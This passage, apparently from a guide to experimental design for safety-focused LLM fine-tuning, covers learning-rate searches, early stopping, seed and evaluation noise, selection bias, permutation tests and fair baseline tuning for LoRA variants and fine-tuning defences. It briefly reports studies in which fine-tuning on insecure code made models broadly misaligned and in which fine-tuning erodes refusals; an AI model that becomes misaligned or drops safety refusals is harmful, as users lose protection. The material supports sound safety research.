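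The size of the correction is less certain. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found that the best rate falls with the square root of the number of steps, a steeper fall than the one-third power given earlier. After a search at one-eighth length, the two rules would divide the rate by 2.8 and 2, respectively. Both rules come from pre-training. For LoRA runs under roughly 100 steps, Thinking Machines Lab suggests a rate about 15 times the best one for full fine-tuning, compared with 10 times for longer runs. It describes the evidence as preliminary, but a plausible reason for the difference is that the added matrix B starts at zero, and updates to A have more effect as B grows.

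Comparing runs before their learning rates have decayed can create the opposite bias, favoring rates that are too low. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) explain this in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* using a loss surface that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. A high rate makes the weights bounce across the steep directions, which keeps the current loss high, but it also moves them faster along the shallow ones. When the rate later decays, the bouncing stops and the high-rate run can overtake the others. In their neural-network experiments, automatic tuning that looked 100 steps ahead chose learning rates that were too small by several orders of magnitude.

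Continuing the survivors in successive halving creates this second problem. With linear decay over 1,000 steps, a run paused at step 125 is still at 87.5% of its peak rate. Continuing it saves compute, but the comparison is probably biased towards low rates. Restarting with a complete schedule at each length biases the comparison towards high rates, but a project team can estimate by how much. The extra three full runs in the table may therefore be worthwhile. Wu and colleagues did not test LoRA, so the size of the bias in the running example is unknown.

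*Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Falcon language model team chose a learning rate by continuing the run that was doing best after warmup. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues instead predict each run's final loss. They found that pre-training loss curves for models of different sizes have nearly the same shape once each is divided by its final loss, provided that the decay schedule, data per parameter and the optimiser's averaging time match. They can therefore fit the shape on small models and use it to predict a large model's final loss from a partial run. Changing the learning rate changes the averaging time and therefore the curve's shape, which is one reason not to compare unfinished runs by current loss alone. *Efficient Hyperparameter Search for Non-Stationary Model Training* (2025) also ranks partial runs by predicted performance before stopping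 the least promising.

### How well early rank predicts final rank

Some of the best evidence from language-model fine-tuning comes from Mahadik and colleagues, who tuned Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. They could usefully rank the settings from checkpoints taken after about 20–30% of training. This supports stopping the weakest runs at 300 steps out of 1,000, but gives much less support to the 125-step round in the halving example.

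Early results seem better at ruling out poor settings than at finding the best one. In *Automatic Configuration of LLM Post-Training Pipelines* (2026), adding early training results improved the overall ranking of settings but made the predicted top few less likely to include the true top few. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) predicted the outcomes of more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs by combining a short trial run with descriptions of the dataset, which worked better than extrapolating from early training alone.

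The most favourable result for stopping runs early comes from small regression and classification tasks, where good models stood out almost immediately. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (2024) found that discarding models after one epoch, out of a possible 100, beat the other stopping rules it tested at every budget. In a LoRA sweep with several learning rates inside the basin, the differences between runs are much smaller, so early rankings should be less reliable.

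Judging runs by the wrong score can do more damage than stopping them too early. In Mahadik and colleagues' DPO sweeps, choosing the setting with the lowest final validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on chat tests, where 0 is the best setting tried and 1 is the worst. For the smallest model, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst one. DPO is an unusually hard case because its loss depends on one of the hyperparameters they varied. Validation loss was a better guide in O'Neill and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning, which is closer to the running example.

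No study seems to have directly tested whether a run's early safety rank predicts its final rank, and the available evidence gives little reason to assume it does. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, safety generally recovered after the second epoch, so a search that discarded the least safe runs at that point could have dropped ones that would have finished well. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that small models' rankings of possible outputs could jump during training while the loss stayed smooth. It did not measure refusals, but a smooth loss curve doesn't guarantee that behaviour is changing smoothly.

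A cautious project would therefore use early validation loss to stop runs that are clearly failing, but would never stop a run because of its early safety score. In the running example, the project could also use the 300-step results to choose which rates to run for 1,000 steps. For each condition, it could keep the best rate at 300 steps and the neighbours on either side, and skip the other two. With three seeds and two conditions, this cuts the full design from 63 full-run equivalents to 51. The smaller design suits a comparison of tuned methods but not a claim about training strength, because the skipped runs may include the high-rate, long-run combinations where refusals collapse.

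### Searching with a cheaper proxy

Another way to save compute is to search on an easier version of the training job and then adjust the best learning rate for the full job. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) describes one such method, TipSweep. A language model is a stack of similar layers called blocks. TipSweep freezes all but the last block, computes the frozen part's outputs once, and reuses them to test every candidate learning rate on the last block alone. It then scales the best rate down for training all the blocks.

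The scaling rule depends on how the computer stores the weights. Suppose k blocks are trainable and each contributes about equally to the fall in loss from one step. At learning rate η, the total fall is then proportional to ηk. If the fall at the best learning rate is about the same for every k, that rate must be proportional to 1/k. This matches the results when training keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights.

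With 16-bit weights (the BF16 format) and no such copy, rounding erases changes too small to reach the next number the format can represent. The share of changes that survive is roughly proportional to η, so the fall in loss is proportional to η² × k and the best rate to k^(−1/2). For a 6.7-billion-parameter code model with 32 blocks, the last-block search gave 2.4e-4 with 32-bit weights and 3.5e-4 with 16-bit weights. Converted for training all 32 blocks, these rates became 7.6e-6 and 6.1e-5. Using the other format's rule would have made either converted rate wrong by a factor of 5.7.

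For a search over 16 learning rates on Llama-2-7B, the method cut arithmetic by a calculated factor of about eight, including the final full run. In tests with the 6.7-billion-parameter model on one high-end GPU, it used about a third of the GPU hours of an ordinary sweep for five rates and a tenth for 20. A slower version ran the search on a consumer GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory. For five rates, it saved no GPU hours, but about 80% of the hours it used were on the cheaper hardware.

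These savings don't carry over directly to the running example, because the main experiments updated the original weights. In a LoRA test on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the exponent was about −1/2 even with 32-bit adapters, which the researchers have not yet explained. If that rule held for a 32-block, 8-billion-parameter model, you would need to divide the best last-block rate by 5.7. The researchers also caution that noise may determine which rate looks best when the curve is flat. Chen, Villar and Hayou's *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) develops a related theory of how the best LoRA rate should change with rank.

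Smaller models can also serve as proxies. Zhou and colleagues tested nine combinations of learning rate and batch size on models with 100 million and 500 million parameters, then predicted the best settings for continued pre-training of an 8-billion-parameter model. To account for the larger model's earlier training, they estimated the compute needed to reach its starting loss from scratch on the new data and added that to the planned compute. They report savings of 70–90% over a grid search. In DPO, however, Mahadik and colleagues found that rankings sometimes changed sharply between neighbouring model sizes and that settings did not carry over reliably to a different dataset.

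For safety research, a proxy is best used to choose the centre of the grid. The safety score still has to come from the full training job, because a model trained with 31 of its 32 blocks frozen may keep refusals that training every block would remove.

### Using the same procedure for every condition

Searching in stages gives the experimenter more chances to favour one method, often unintentionally. An extra round around a promising result looks diligent, but it gives that method a better chance of a high score. At the curvature used earlier, halving a spacing of √10 on a log scale reduces the worst regret from 1.4 points to about 0.4. An extra round for one method could therefore create a one-point gap even without any luck. That matters because real differences are often small. Lee and colleagues compared nine LoRA variants with ordinary LoRA and found that peak scores were within 1–2%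 once each method had a well-tuned learning rate.

Every condition should therefore get the same refinement procedure, written down before the first run. The procedure should specify the starting grid, the number of rounds, the selection score, how to handle ties, and when to stop a run. The learning rates may differ, since each condition is refined around its own best point. If one condition needs more runs under the edge rule, the others should get the same number of extra runs. Failed and stopped runs should count towards the total.

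When deciding which runs to stop early, settings should be compared only with others in the same condition. A protective method may learn more slowly at first, so a cut-off shared across conditions could discard it before its final score is known. After the search, the best setting in each condition needs fresh runs to confirm it, because the winning run's score is likely to be too favourable.

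## More sweep points or more random seeds

Repeating a chosen setting with new seeds takes runs that could have tried more settings. Extra sweep points make the sweep less likely to miss the right learning rate or a region where refusals collapse. Extra seeds can't find a better learning rate, but they show how much the score would change if someone repeated the same recipe. With only one seed per rate, the rate that scored best may have been lucky.

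### Which varies more

In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained models on recorded behaviour to control simulated robots and play Atari games, using ten algorithms and 114 datasets. Scores varied more across hyperparameter settings than across seeds in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, and in 83% after they removed outlier settings. Among the best quarter of settings, however, scores varied about as much across seeds as across settings.

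Early in a search, it is usually better to use the next run to try a new setting than to repeat an old one with a new seed. Once the search has reached settings that work well, changing the setting affects the score about as much as changing the seed, so a small lead is weak evidence that one setting is better unless the runs are repeated with more seeds.

The 92% figure depends on how wide the search was, because a wide range includes many useless settings. These models were also trained from scratch, with several hyperparameters varying at once. A LoRA sweep covering two orders of magnitude around a sensible default probably starts much closer to good settings, so seeds matter sooner.

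The study also found that, on the robot-control and navigation tasks, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25–50 of 200 trials, but the ranking of algorithms took longer to settle. A project can therefore have a good setting for each of two safety methods and still not know which method is better.

### A model of the noise

The score of a single run has three parts:

score = μ + seed noise + evaluation noise

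Here μ is the setting's average score over all possible seeds. Seed noise has standard deviation σ. Evaluation noise comes from scoring a limited sample of replies. If one reply's result has standard deviation ω and the evaluation uses m independent replies, this noise has standard deviation ω/√m. The total for one run is

τ = √(σ² + ω²/m)

Evaluating the same trained model several times measures the evaluation noise alone. Retraining with new seeds measures τ, and subtracting the evaluation noise variance from τ² gives σ².

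Fraser and colleagues did both. When they evaluated one fine-tuned model five times at a sampling temperature of 0.7 (a moderate amount of randomness in word choice), the results varied enough that luck could have affected a researcher's interpretation. Results generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals.

Their most variable case across training seeds, the 0.73 to 0.82 range mentioned earlier, gives a rough estimate of σ. Five normally distributed values have an average range of 2.33 standard deviations, so τ is about 3.9 percentage points. Sampling one reply to each of 440 prompts adds at most about 2.0 points of noise at this level of harmfulness, and subtracting that variance leaves at least 3.3 points for σ. This was the widest spread among many cases, so typical seed noise is probably lower.

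Other recent measurements show how much the balance differs between projects:

- *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.9 to 1.6 points across three LoRA seeds on four reading and reasoning tests, using a model with 0.8 billion parameters.
- In another LoRA project, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error that papers usually quote.
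- *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapted image-and-text models by training a small piece of their input. Retraining with new seeds varied the scores by 12–43% of their average, but re-evaluating a fixed model moved them by at most 0.51 points.
- *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) repeated a jailbreak evaluation five times with 100 prompts. The safety rates of unmodified models had standard deviations of up to 4.8 points without any retraining.
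- *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that refusal decisions flipped between repeats at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

Evaluation noise is a serious problem for small sets of jailbreak prompts but a minor one for some capability tests, so each project has to measure how much it matters for its own evaluations.

Seed noise can change a paper's main conclusion. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code and tested whether they became broadly misaligned compared with copies trained on secure code. They used two seeds and scored 720 replies from each trained model. The effect was statistically significant in two models with one seed and in five with the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 was affected with both seeds, but the difference in alignment was 3.06 points on a ten-point scale with one and 4.42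 with the other.

Some safety effects are large enough that seed noise hardly matters. *DACE* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with two safety methods, using three seeds for each. The main safety differences were 10 to 100 times the spread between seeds. Small differences in following instructions and answering harmless requests were no larger than seed noise, and the paper treats them as noise. Most of its other results come from single runs.

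### Why the best run looks too good

Suppose a sweep tries k settings that are all equally good, with one run at each, and the experimenter reports the highest score. In units of τ, the noise in each score is a standard normal value. As with tuning curves, the highest of k such values is below z with probability Φ(z)^k, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Differentiating gives the density of the highest value, and its average is

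c(k) = ∫ z × k × φ(z) × Φ(z)^(k−1) dz

where φ is the normal density. The reported score is therefore too high by c(k) × τ on average:

| Runs compared, k | Average bias, in units of τ |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 15 | 1.74 |
| 40 | 2.16 |

If τ is 2 points, the best of the running example's 15 sweep points looks about 3.5 points better than it is. Most of this bias comes from the first few runs, so small sweeps also overstate their best result.

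Real settings are not equally good, which reduces the bias. If their true averages are normally distributed with standard deviation δ, the best observed score exceeds the overall average by c(k) × √(δ² + τ²). On average, noise accounts for a share τ²/(δ² + τ²) of that excess, so the bias is

c(k) × τ²/√(δ² + τ²)

This is 71% of the bias for equal settings when δ equals τ, and 32% when δ is three times τ. Omi and colleagues found that, within the top quarter, results vary about as much across settings as across seeds, which suggests that most of the bias remains in a sweep confined to good settings.

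This bias creates a false difference between methods when one is tuned more than the other. If a new method gets ten runs and the baseline gets one, the new method gets an advantage of up to 1.54τ even if the two are identical. Giving both methods ten runs cancels the bias only if their scores are equally noisy and respond similarly to the settings.

### Selection runs and confirmation runs

Using separate runs to choose a setting and to measure it removes the bias. After the selection runs, confirmation runs repeat the chosen setting with fresh seeds, and only their scores go into the reported average. Their noise is independent of the noise in the selection runs, so their expected score is μ for that setting.

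Averaging the winning selection run with the confirmation runs brings back some of the bias. With five equally good settings and two confirmation runs, the average of the three scores is too high by 1.16τ/3, or about 0.39τ. Confirming several settings and reporting the best one also brings back bias, because the confirmation runs are then used for selection.

This separation is standard in research on automatic software tuning. *ParamILS* (Hutter, Hoos and colleagues, 2009) defines a setting's test performance using problems and seeds that the tuning program did not use, because the setting's score during tuning is a biased estimate.

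Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017), in *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration*, tuned a randomised logic-puzzle solver on a single puzzle, so that only the seeds differed between tuning and testing. Tuning with one fixed seed quickly produced the best tuning score, but the result did not carry over to 1,000 fresh seeds. Tuning with 10 or 100 seeds was slower but generalised better. The tuning program's standard method, which runs more seeds on the best settings, was fast and gave the best results on fresh seeds.

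A fine-tuning project could copy that approach by running every setting once, then rerunning the best few with more seeds. Using one seed for the whole sweep is riskier because the winner may depend on that seed's data order.

Confirmation runs correct the reported score but not the choice of setting. If noise led the experimenter to pick the second-best learning rate, the confirmation runs give an unbiased estimate of that rate's score.

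Additional random seeds are also unnecessary when the claim concerns one trained model rather than a recipe. A company about to release a particular set of weights needs to know how those weights behave, so it should re-evaluate them on fresh prompts rather than retrain with new seeds, which would produce different models.

### Three ways to use 12 runs

Twelve runs at one step count could test 12 learning rates once each, six twice or four three times. The table assumes learning rates evenly spaced over two decades, including both ends, the curvature of 8.6 used earlier, and noise of one point per run.

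| | 12 rates × 1 seed | 6 rates × 2 seeds | 4 rates × 3 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio between neighbouring rates | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Worst regret from the spacing (points) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Standard error of the average at one rate (points) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Standard error of a fitted parabola at mid-range (points) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Bias of the best average if all rates are equal (points) | 1.63 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
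| Independent comparisons between repeats | 0 | 6 | 8 |

The design with three seeds seems the most precise when each learning rate is considered separately. Fitting a curve across the rates removes that advantage because every run helps to estimate the whole curve. The fitted curve's error at the middle of the range is almost the same in all three designs, and smaller than the error of any single rate's average.

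Spreading the runs over more rates therefore loses little precision at mid-range and gives a better check on the curve's shape. A parabola has three coefficients, so four rates leave one degree of freedom for detecting a departure from it, six leave three, and 12 leave nine. If refusals collapse above some threshold, 12 rates locate it to within a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 4.6 for four rates.

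Only repeated runs at the same setting can measure the noise without assuming a shape for the curve. With 12 single runs, a high score at 3e-4 could be noise or a real bump that the fitted parabola misses. Repeats can also show that the noise depends on the setting, for example when two runs at 1e-3 keep nearly all refusals and a third with a different seed loses most of them. An average hides that result, which is important for anyone deciding whether a recipe is safe to use.

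For this curvature and noise level, six rates with two seeds each is a sensible compromise. The spacing between rates is then close to the ratio of about 2.6 at which worst regret equals the noise. Four rates make sense when the noise is much larger or the curve is known to be very flat. Twelve make sense when a sharp change is the main concern, though the experimenter should then choose the best rate from the fitted curve, not from the highest single score.

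### How many replies to sample per run

Sampling more replies reduces evaluation noise but leaves less money for training. Let C be the cost of training one run and c the cost of generating and scoring one reply. A budget B pays for B/(C + mc) runs with m replies each, so the variance of their average score is

(σ² + ω²/m) × (C + mc)/B

Multiplying out gives two terms that depend on m: σ²mc, which grows with m, and ω²C/m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

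m = (ω/σ) × √(C/c)

The budget doesn't appear in this formula. A larger budget should pay for more runs, not for more replies per run.

In the running example, a full training run costs $3.52. Evaluating 9,200 replies costs $2.66, or about 0.029 cents each, so √(C/c) is about 110. If the model refuses 90% of harmful requests, a single yes-or-no result has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30 percentage points. With seed noise of 2 points, the best number of replies per run is (30 / 2) × 110, or about 1,650.

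The planned evaluation of five replies to each of 1,840 prompts is much too large for comparing recipes. With one reply per prompt, a run costs 4.05 dollars instead of 6.18, and the variance of its score rises only from 4.1 to 4.5 square points. The same budget then covers about 50% more runs, which reduces the variance of the average score across runs by 28%.

Small departures from the best number of prompts matter little, but the best number itself can change a lot with a few inputs. If judging each reply takes as much compute as generating it, the best number falls by a factor of √2. If seed noise is 1 point instead of 2, the best number doubles. For a 100-step run, which takes a tenth as much compute to train, it is about 520. Short runs can therefore be evaluated on fewer prompts, though comparisons across step counts should still use the prompts the runs have in common.

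### Errors that more seeds do not shrink

The formula assumes that each run is evaluated on a fresh sample of prompts. Most projects reuse one fixed set, so any sampling error in that set affects every run. If the set happens to contain unusually easy prompts, the model trained with each seed looks safer than it is.

Suppose a model always refuses 80% of possible prompts and refuses the other 20% half the time, so its overall refusal rate is 90%. The variance of a single result is 0.09, of which 0.04 comes from differences between prompts and 0.05 from randomness in the replies. With 440 prompts, the choice of prompts adds an error of √(0.04/440), or about 0.95 points. With σ at 2 points and one reply per prompt, ten seeds reduce the rest of the error to about 0.7 points. A hundred seeds would reduce it to 0.2 points, but the error from the choice of prompts would still be 0.95 points.

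*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same split between noise from the replies and noise from the choice of questions. It recommends comparing models question by question, because much of the variation in question difficulty then cancels. Reusing prompts therefore helps when the claim is that one method refuses more often than another. It helps less when the claim is that a model refuses at least 95% of harmful requests, which needs more prompts. If the claim is only about the score on one named benchmark, its prompts are the whole population, so there is no error from the choice of prompts.

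Reusing prompts can also lead to the mistake of counting each prompt as a separate training run. Testing 1,840 prompts on one trained model per method can show that those two models differ, but it still provides only one training run per method. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) states that the 200 questions in its experiment do not count as 200 independent training seeds. It averages the results within each seed and compares the averages.

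Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give a general formula for errors that runs have in common. If each of k scores has variance V and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρV

As k grows, the first term goes to zero, but the second approaches ρV. Any number of runs with ρ = 0.2 can therefore be no more informative than five independent runs.

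Their remedy is to randomise as many sources of variation as possible. They tested this on five tasks, including image recognition and fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, and repeated training 200 times for each source of randomness. The choice of data examples caused the most variation. Starting weights caused less than half as much, about the same as data order and the randomness in hyperparameter search.

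The ideal procedure would repeat the whole hyperparameter search for every score, which took 1,070 hours for 100 scores. Searching once and then retraining 100 times took 21 hours, but made all the scores depend on one search. When only the starting weights varied between retrainings, the 100 scores were at best about as good as two from the ideal procedure. When everything except the search varied, they were as good as 2 to 100 ideal scores, depending on the task.

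In a fine-tuning project, each seed should have its own data order, adapter initialisation and, where a larger pool exists, sample of training examples and test prompts. Both conditions being compared should use the same samples for a given seed, so that the comparison stays matched. If the claim is about one fixed dataset, the training examples should stay fixed, because resampling them would change the question.

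Changing the seed may not change every random part of training. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed set the starting weights but was not passed to the program that shuffled the data, so all three repeats saw the examples in the same order. The paper describes its standard deviations as lower bounds. Printing the first batch from two runs with different seeds is enough to catch this error.

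### What three, four or five seeds can show

A permutation test measures how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If the two conditions are the same, their labels are arbitrary, so the test reassigns the labels in every possible way and calculates the share of assignments that give at least as large a difference. That share is the p-value, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

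With n seeds in each condition, a permutation test considers the C(2n, n) ways to divide the 2n runs into two equal groups. Even if every run in one condition beats every run in the other, the actual assignment and the one with the condition labels swapped are equally extreme. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/C(2n, n), twice the one-sided minimum that *Moment based gene set tests* (2014) gives for two equal groups.

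If the runs come in n matched pairs, the test can only swap labels within each pair, which gives 2^n possible assignments. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) proves that the minimum p-value is then 2/2^n.

| Seeds per condition | Smallest p-value, separate runs | Smallest p-value, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
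| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |

With three seeds per condition, this test can't produce a p-value below 0.05, however large the effect. With four, it can, but only if the two sets of scores don't overlap at all. Testing five learning rates separately lowers the threshold to 0.01 (0.05 divided by five), which requires at least five seeds per condition.

Matched pairs need at least six seeds to reach significance at 0.05. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) has five pairs, so it does not claim significance. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) recommends claiming a small improvement only if both a confidence interval and a paired test support it. Claims based on five seeds or fewer can rarely meet that standard, but the paper considers this caution useful for small improvements.

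These minimums are limits of the test and don't make a large effect doubtful. A t-test, which assumes normally distributed noise, can reach much smaller p-values, such as about 0.004 when two conditions with three seeds each differ by five standard deviations. Assuming normal noise seems reasonable near the best settings, where the repeated ResNet18 runs described earlier had normally distributed scores, but it is doubtful where some seeds collapse and others don't. Three seeds are plenty for differences as large as the main ones in *DACE*.

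Small differences require far more runs. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest calling method A meaningfully better if it beats method B in at least 75% of paired runs. With normal, independent noise, that corresponds to a difference of about 0.95 standard deviations. By their formula, detecting it with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 5% miss rate takes 29 runs per method, or 58 in total, which exceeds the running example's budget. With a 20% miss rate, it takes 17 per method. Few fine-tuning projects have enough runs to detect a difference the size of their seed noise, so most should plan to detect only differences two or three times as large.

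Failing to find a difference between two methods is not evidence that they are equally safe. In a small DPO experiment, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) measured differences of 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 with three paired seeds. The 95% interval for the average ran from −0.023 to 0.069, and the permutation p-value was 0.25. The paper points out that to show there is no important benefit, the whole interval would have to lie inside a range chosen in advance as too small to matter. The same applies to a claim that a method that uses less compute preserves refusals just as well.

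Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to recognise that five runs of one model may be worth more than one run each of five models, particularly when a paper claims that one mitigation is safer than another.

### Sharing seeds between conditions

Using seeds 1 to 5 in both conditions can cancel some of the noise. If runs that share a seed have scores with correlation ρ, the difference between the two averages has variance

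2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

Independent runs have ρ = 0. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing when in doubt, since it may help and should do no harm.

How much it helps to compare two runs with the same seed depends on what the runs share. SafeLoRA can start from the same trained weights as the LoRA run it is compared with, so much of the seed noise should cancel. Two LoRA runs with different loss functions can share the data order and the starting adapter matrices. LoRA and PiSSA can share the data order but not the starting matrices, and conditions with different training datasets share very little.

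Sharing only part of the randomness between runs may cancel little of the noise. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five small language models for each of three kinds of variation. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Fixing the data order removed 1 − (0.0076/0.0082)², or about 14%, of the variance, and fixing the starting weights removed about 23%. With only five models per estimate, these reductions could be due to chance. Small differences between runs seem to grow during training until they produce nearly the full amount of noise.

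A paired analysis also has less information for estimating the noise. With three seeds, a 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors on either side of the average difference, compared with 2.78 for an unpaired analysis. Pairing narrows the interval only if it reduces the standard error enough to compensate, which typically requires ρ above 0.58. With five seeds, the multipliers are 2.78 and 2.31, and ρ must exceed about 0.31.

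Sharing seeds across conditions takes no extra compute, so the experimenter should do it wherever the conditions allow. With three to five seeds, an unpaired analysis is usually the better default unless the conditions share trained weights or a pilot has shown a high correlation between their results. If sharing seeds creates a positive correlation, the unpaired analysis overstates the error, which is safer than understating it. The experimenter has to choose the analysis before seeing the results, because picking whichever one gives the smaller p-value amounts to reporting the best of several tries.

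## Dividing runs among experimental conditions

Most safety claims are comparisons between conditions, such as ordinary LoRA and a variant meant to protect refusals. Each condition added to a fixed budget leaves fewer runs for the others. Skipping the separate learning-rate searches and training every condition at one rate saves runs, but it often spoils the comparison because that rate suits some methods better than others.

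### Separate searches for each method

Lee and colleagues surveyed LoRA papers and counted a paper as tuning the learning rate only if it tried at least three values for ordinary LoRA, so tuning only the new method didn't qualify. Most of the papers didn't meet this standard. The researchers then ran learning-rate searches themselves for ordinary LoRA and nine variants, with up to 16 rates per method and three runs at each rate.

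In a comparison of ten methods for training Qwen3-0.6B on mathematics, the best scores fell within 0.84 points of one another, but the best learning rates differed much more. PiSSA's was a tenth of ordinary LoRA's, and those of two other variants, OLoRA and LoRA-GA, were an eighteenth. In tests of four variants on larger models, the gap between the best and worst peak scores ranged from 0.4 to 1.8 points.

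More of the results for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model show how a fixed rate can decide the winner:

| Learning rate | LoRA (%) | PiSSA (%) | PiSSA's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1e-4 | 15.7 | 19.5 | +3.9 |
| 2e-4 | 17.5 | 20.7 | +3.1 |
| 3.6e-4 | 19.7 | 20.6 | +0.9 |
| 6.3e-4 | 20.5 | 19.1 | −1.4 |
| 1.1e-3 | 19.8 | 15.5 | −4.3 |
| 3.6e-3 | 1.5 | 5.8 | +4.3 |

At 3.6e-3 PiSSA leads again, but only because ordinary LoRA has collapsed further.

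The best learning rates probably differ because the loss curves more sharply at some methods' starting points than at others'. Suppose the loss in one direction is ½λw², where w is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. A gradient step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηλ)w. If η is above 2/λ, each step overshoots by more than the last, so the most sharply curved direction limits the learning rate. Lee and colleagues measured the largest curvature at the start of training. For PiSSA it was about 10 times ordinary LoRA's, which matches PiSSA's tenfold lower best rate. For OLoRA and LoRA-GA it was up to 100 times LoRA's, but their best rates were only 18 times lower. Curvature therefore seems to predict the direction of the shift better than its size.

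*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) found a similar pattern at low rates. Variants such as LoRA+, which trains the matrix B at 16 times the base rate, beat ordinary LoRA at small learning rates, but their lead shrank as ordinary LoRA approached its peak. Some of LoRA+'s advantage at a low base rate probably comes simply from using a higher rate. On one group of classification tasks, ordinary LoRA's average score rose from 54.2 at 1e-6 to 90.8 at 5e-4, so a badly chosen shared rate can lower the baseline's score by more than 30 points.

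Testing sixteen rates with ten methods and three seeds would take 480 runs for a single model and task, but a much coarser search would have been enough. Keeping every second rate from the Gemma experiment gives a spacing of √10, as in the running example. PiSSA's best score is then 0.2 or 0.8 points higher than ordinary LoRA's, depending on where the grid starts, and neither difference is clearly larger than the noise.

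Lee and colleagues also found that the ratio of each variant's best learning rate to ordinary LoRA's was fairly stable across models and tasks. A project can therefore use published ratios to centre each method's grid. The ratios are approximate, since PiSSA's best rate was 10 times lower than LoRA's on Qwen but about 3 times lower on Gemma, a difference of one grid step.

These experiments measured task accuracy, so they don't show whether the variants preserve refusals equally well. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some variants may still retain more of what the model knew before.

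### When a shared rate is fair

In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) found that the ranking of safety methods stayed the same as they raised the shared fine-tuning rate from 1e-6 to 1e-4, although the methods generally held up less well at higher rates. These methods modify image generators to stop them producing harmful pictures, such as nudity or violence. The researchers fine-tuned the modified models on harmless images and measured how much of the harmful output returned.

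The two studies differ in who chooses the learning rate. Someone who trains with PiSSA can pick a rate that suits it, so a fair comparison has to let PiSSA use such a rate. In *SPQR*, the safety method is applied before fine-tuning begins, and a later user picks the rate for their own purposes, probably without knowing which safety method the developer used. A shared rate tests every safety method under the same conditions, whereas tuning the rate to help each one would not reflect how these users choose it.

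The evidence for a stable ranking is limited, because Alam and colleagues varied the learning rate for only a representative subset of methods and list a single random seed. The order also changed considerably between full fine-tuning and LoRA. The method UCE fell from second of 11 to seventh, and Scissorhands rose from eighth to third. The LoRA runs were also shorter, so the type of fine-tuning may not explain the whole change. For claims about how methods rank, a second type of fine-tuning is probably a better use of runs than a second learning rate.

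Defences that act during fine-tuning are harder to classify. *AsFT* trained every method at a learning rate of 5e-5 in its main comparison. Across five mixtures of harmless and harmful data, the average share of harmful replies was 4.1% for AsFT, 16.2% for SafeInstr and 14.8% for BEA. SafeInstr and BEA work well only in a narrow range of learning rates, so searching for each method's best rate separately might have reduced the gap.

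Whether each defence should get its own learning-rate search depends on who would set the rate in practice. A company that runs the whole fine-tuning process can choose a rate to suit its defence, so each defence should have its own search. If customers choose the rate, working across a wide range of rates is an advantage, and the experimenter should test all the defences at the same several rates.

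### How much tuning the baseline can do

The baseline needs tuning as much as the new method does. Kim and colleagues started from the settings Qi and colleagues used in 2023, including a learning rate of 2e-5, and then tuned the learning rate, batch size and amount of training. They compared this tuned baseline with their method, which keeps a running average of the weights so that the model stays closer to its original state.

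| Model and training data | Harmful replies, default baseline | Tuned baseline | Weight averaging | Share of the reduction that tuning achieves alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 16.0% | 4.6% | 2.7% | 86% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 18.5% | 8.1% | 3.1% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Dolly | 63.5% | 13.3% | 3.1% | 83% |
| Phi-3, Dolly | 49.0% | 18.3% | 1.5% | 65% |

Without the tuned baseline, weight averaging would have received credit for the whole reduction. For Llama-2-7B on Dolly, the remaining gap is about 10 of the 520 test prompts, which could easily be noise. The gaps in the other three rows are larger.

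Kim and colleagues also tested a common defence that mixes safety examples into the training data. It reduced harmful replies to 4.8% on Dolly and 9.8% on Alpaca, slightly worse than the tuned baseline, which used no safety examples. Compared only with the default baseline, the defence would seem to remove 70% of harmful replies on Dolly and 47% on Alpaca.

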